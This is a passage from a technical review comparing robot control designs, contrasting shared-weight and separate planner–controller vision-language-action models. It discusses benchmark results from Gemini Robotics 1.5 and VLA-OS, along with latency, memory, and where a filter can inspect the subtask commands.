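Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines both designs. A vision-language model called the orchestrator plans the overall task and sends commands to a VLA, which can write shorter steps before it moves. If the user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator can check the weather forecast and then send "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA writes "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and may then write a step as small as "move the gripper to the left".

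The VLA adds these phrases to its input before it computes the action. The orchestrator's command stays in that input, so it can affect the movement directly as well as through the phrases, much as the task prompt can in π∗0.6.

The developers compared the full system with the VLA alone on eight long tasks, leaving the VLA's own writing switched on. The VLA alone reached progress scores of at most 44%, while the full system often came close to 80%. The comparison was far from even, because the VLA is a smaller model trained mainly to produce actions, and some of the tasks required a web search, which the orchestrator handles in this system.

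A fairer comparison kept the VLA and changed only the orchestrator. The failure rate was 44.5% with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator and 22% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind had trained further for reasoning about physical scenes. Most of the improvement came from fewer planning errors, which fell from 25.5% to 9%. The same VLA also failed to complete a step less often, with these failures falling from 13% to 9%. Clearer commands may have helped it, or the difference may be chance.

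What a planner has learned can clearly matter even where its number of parameters doesn't, so this result need not conflict with the finding by Hu and colleagues that a bigger planner is hardly better. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* tested a planner with different training, not just a different size, and its tasks were harder. In some of them the robot had to remember how a desk was arranged and restore it later. A better planner has less room to improve results on simpler tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl and a mug on a plate.

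### The closest thing to a matched comparison

Testing whether separate weights help requires starting from the same network, using the same data and inputs, and changing only whether the planner and controller share weights. None of the three studies above did this. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer in *VLA-OS*, where they built several robot models on the same backbone, with half a billion parameters in most tests, and trained them on the same recordings.

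The models could plan in words, in marked locations on the camera image, or by generating a picture of the goal. A model with no planning at all succeeded in 66.0% of trials on LIBERO-Long. The others scored as follows:

| | Plan in words | Picture of the goal | All three kinds of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained to plan but not planning during the task | 68.0% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| One network that plans and then acts | 60.5% | 67.5% | 50.7% |
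| Separate planner and controller | 63.5% | 71.7% | 74.2% |

When plans were written in words, separate networks scored 3 points higher than a single network that planned and then acted, but both scored lower than the model that never planned. The best result in that column came from a model that had learned to write plans but wrote none during the task, which fits the earlier evidence that much of the benefit comes from training.

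The gap is much larger, at 23.5 points, with all three kinds of plan. Gao and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. A full plan takes roughly 2,000 tokens, and in the single network the part that computes actions attends to the planning part's activations at every layer, so mistakes in the plan can disrupt the action computation throughout. The separate controller gets the finished plan and its own view of the scene. In one example, both systems' plans had the same small errors, but only the separate controller corrected for them.

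This explanation is about inputs more than weights. In the single network, the action part received no images directly, only activations from the rest of the model. The separate controller received the images, along with extra image and language features from other pretrained models. It also had access to the internal activations of the planner's backbone, so it could get information about the instruction from sources other than the plan. It had more such sources than the single network's action part did. Given these differences, the 23.5-point gap doesn't show that separate weights are better.

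Gao and colleagues also found the two designs about equal on other benchmarks, with scores of 49% and 48%, for example, on tasks with a robotic hand. The single network in this comparison appears to be the version that doesn't plan during the task, because its LIBERO-Long score matches that version's best result. If so, these results don't apply to networks that write a step and then act on it.

A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a network on both planning and control, and two more copies on one job each. In both systems, only the decoded words would pass from the planning step to the control step. If each copy had 3 billion parameters, the separate pair would have 6 billion in total but use only 3 billion at each step. A shared network could match the pair on either count, so the experiment would need shared networks of both 3 billion and 6 billion parameters.

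### Separate weights or only words

A two-model robot usually has separate weights for its planner and controller, and passes only words from one to the other. A system can have either feature without the other, though it is easy to credit one with the other's benefits. On the most likely reading, π0.5 uses shared weights but passes only words. The two-network system of Gao and colleagues has separate weights but passes activations as well as words.

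| Advantage | Does it need separate weights? | Does it need words as the only link? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request reaches the controller only through the command | No | Yes |
| A different planner can take over | No | Yes, in practice |
| Engineers can retrain the planner without changing the controller | Yes | No |
| A person or filter can reliably change the command | No | Yes |
| The planner knows what the controller can do | No | No |
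| Training on movements can't damage the planner | Yes | No |
| The planner remembers earlier steps | No | No |
| The arms keep moving during planning | No | No |

The planner passes only words to the controller, but the controllers in Hi Robot and π0.5 also have cameras and joint readings, so either could ignore its command and do what the scene suggests. Engineers have to address this when training the controller, no matter where the command comes from. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on requests that contradict its training data, such as putting the trash in the bin for dishes and the dishes in the trash. They report that it did much better than their earlier models, and take this as a sign that it follows language better.

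**Replacing the planner.** Black and colleagues didn't need a second set of weights to let GPT-4 or a person write π0.5's subtasks, because the controller accepts any text. Permanently improving π0.5's planning through further training, however, would change the backbone that its controller also uses, so engineers would have to test the robot's movements again. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, replacing the orchestrator leaves the VLA unchanged.

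A person or a software filter can inspect a subtask such as "pick up the knife" and block it before the controller step, whether the system uses one network or two. Hi Robot already edits the text at this point to remove the spoken reply. Such an edit is reliable only if nothing else carries the old command. In the two-network system of Gao and colleagues, the planner's activations could still contain information about the knife after someone deleted the word from the plan. A filter must also work at the right level of detail. One placed between the orchestrator and the VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* could check "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" but none of the smaller steps that the VLA then writes.

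A planner needs to know what its controller can do, but Hi Robot's two models learn about each other's abilities only from the training examples, as the paper acknowledges. Sharing weights doesn't solve this by itself. π0.5's planner learns to predict the labels that people wrote, and this training doesn't penalise it for naming a cup that the controller can't grasp. The sessions in which people directed the robot do provide this information, but a separate planner could learn from them equally well. Hu and colleagues gave the planner this information without any training. They ran ten episodes of a task, had a model summarise what the controller could and couldn't do, and gave the planner the summary. Success rose from 52.4% to 60.0% on long tasks and from 72.6% to 80.3% on reasoning tasks.

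A separate planner never trains on robot movements, so it can't forget what it learned from the web as a result. A single network does train on them, so it needs a remedy such as knowledge insulation.

However, separating the planner from the controller didn't help a robot retain older tasks. When Gao and colleagues trained their models on ten tasks in sequence, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 45 percentage points with two networks, 43 with one network, and 32 with the model that didn't plan.

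When one network does both jobs, learning to write subtasks also seems to improve its control of the robot. A separate controller doesn't get this benefit unless it starts from a network that already has that training.

**Memory.** Any planner can receive a record of earlier steps as text. The planner that Ai and colleagues trained from a person's coaching gets a list of its past subtasks, and nothing would prevent a single network from using one too. On tabletop tasks where everything stays in view, Hu and colleagues found little benefit from a longer record: the planner did about as well with one previous step as with the whole episode. (Their figures for a record of three steps disagree, at 58.2% in one table and 52.4% in the others, but neither suggests that more history helps.)

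Using two models can reduce delay because one can plan while the other moves the arms. Engineers could do the same with a single network by loading two copies of it, though this would use more memory. The length of the text may affect delay more than the number of networks does. In the two-network system of Gao and colleagues, planning in words took 1.92 seconds, largely because the model wrote a long passage one token at a time.

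Hu and colleagues assumed that delay was not critical and tested only scenes in which nothing moves unless the robot moves it. In a real kitchen, someone might take the plate away two seconds after the planner writes "pick up the plate". With eight seconds between commands, the controller would have an outdated command for the next six seconds and could detect that the plate was gone only through its own cameras.
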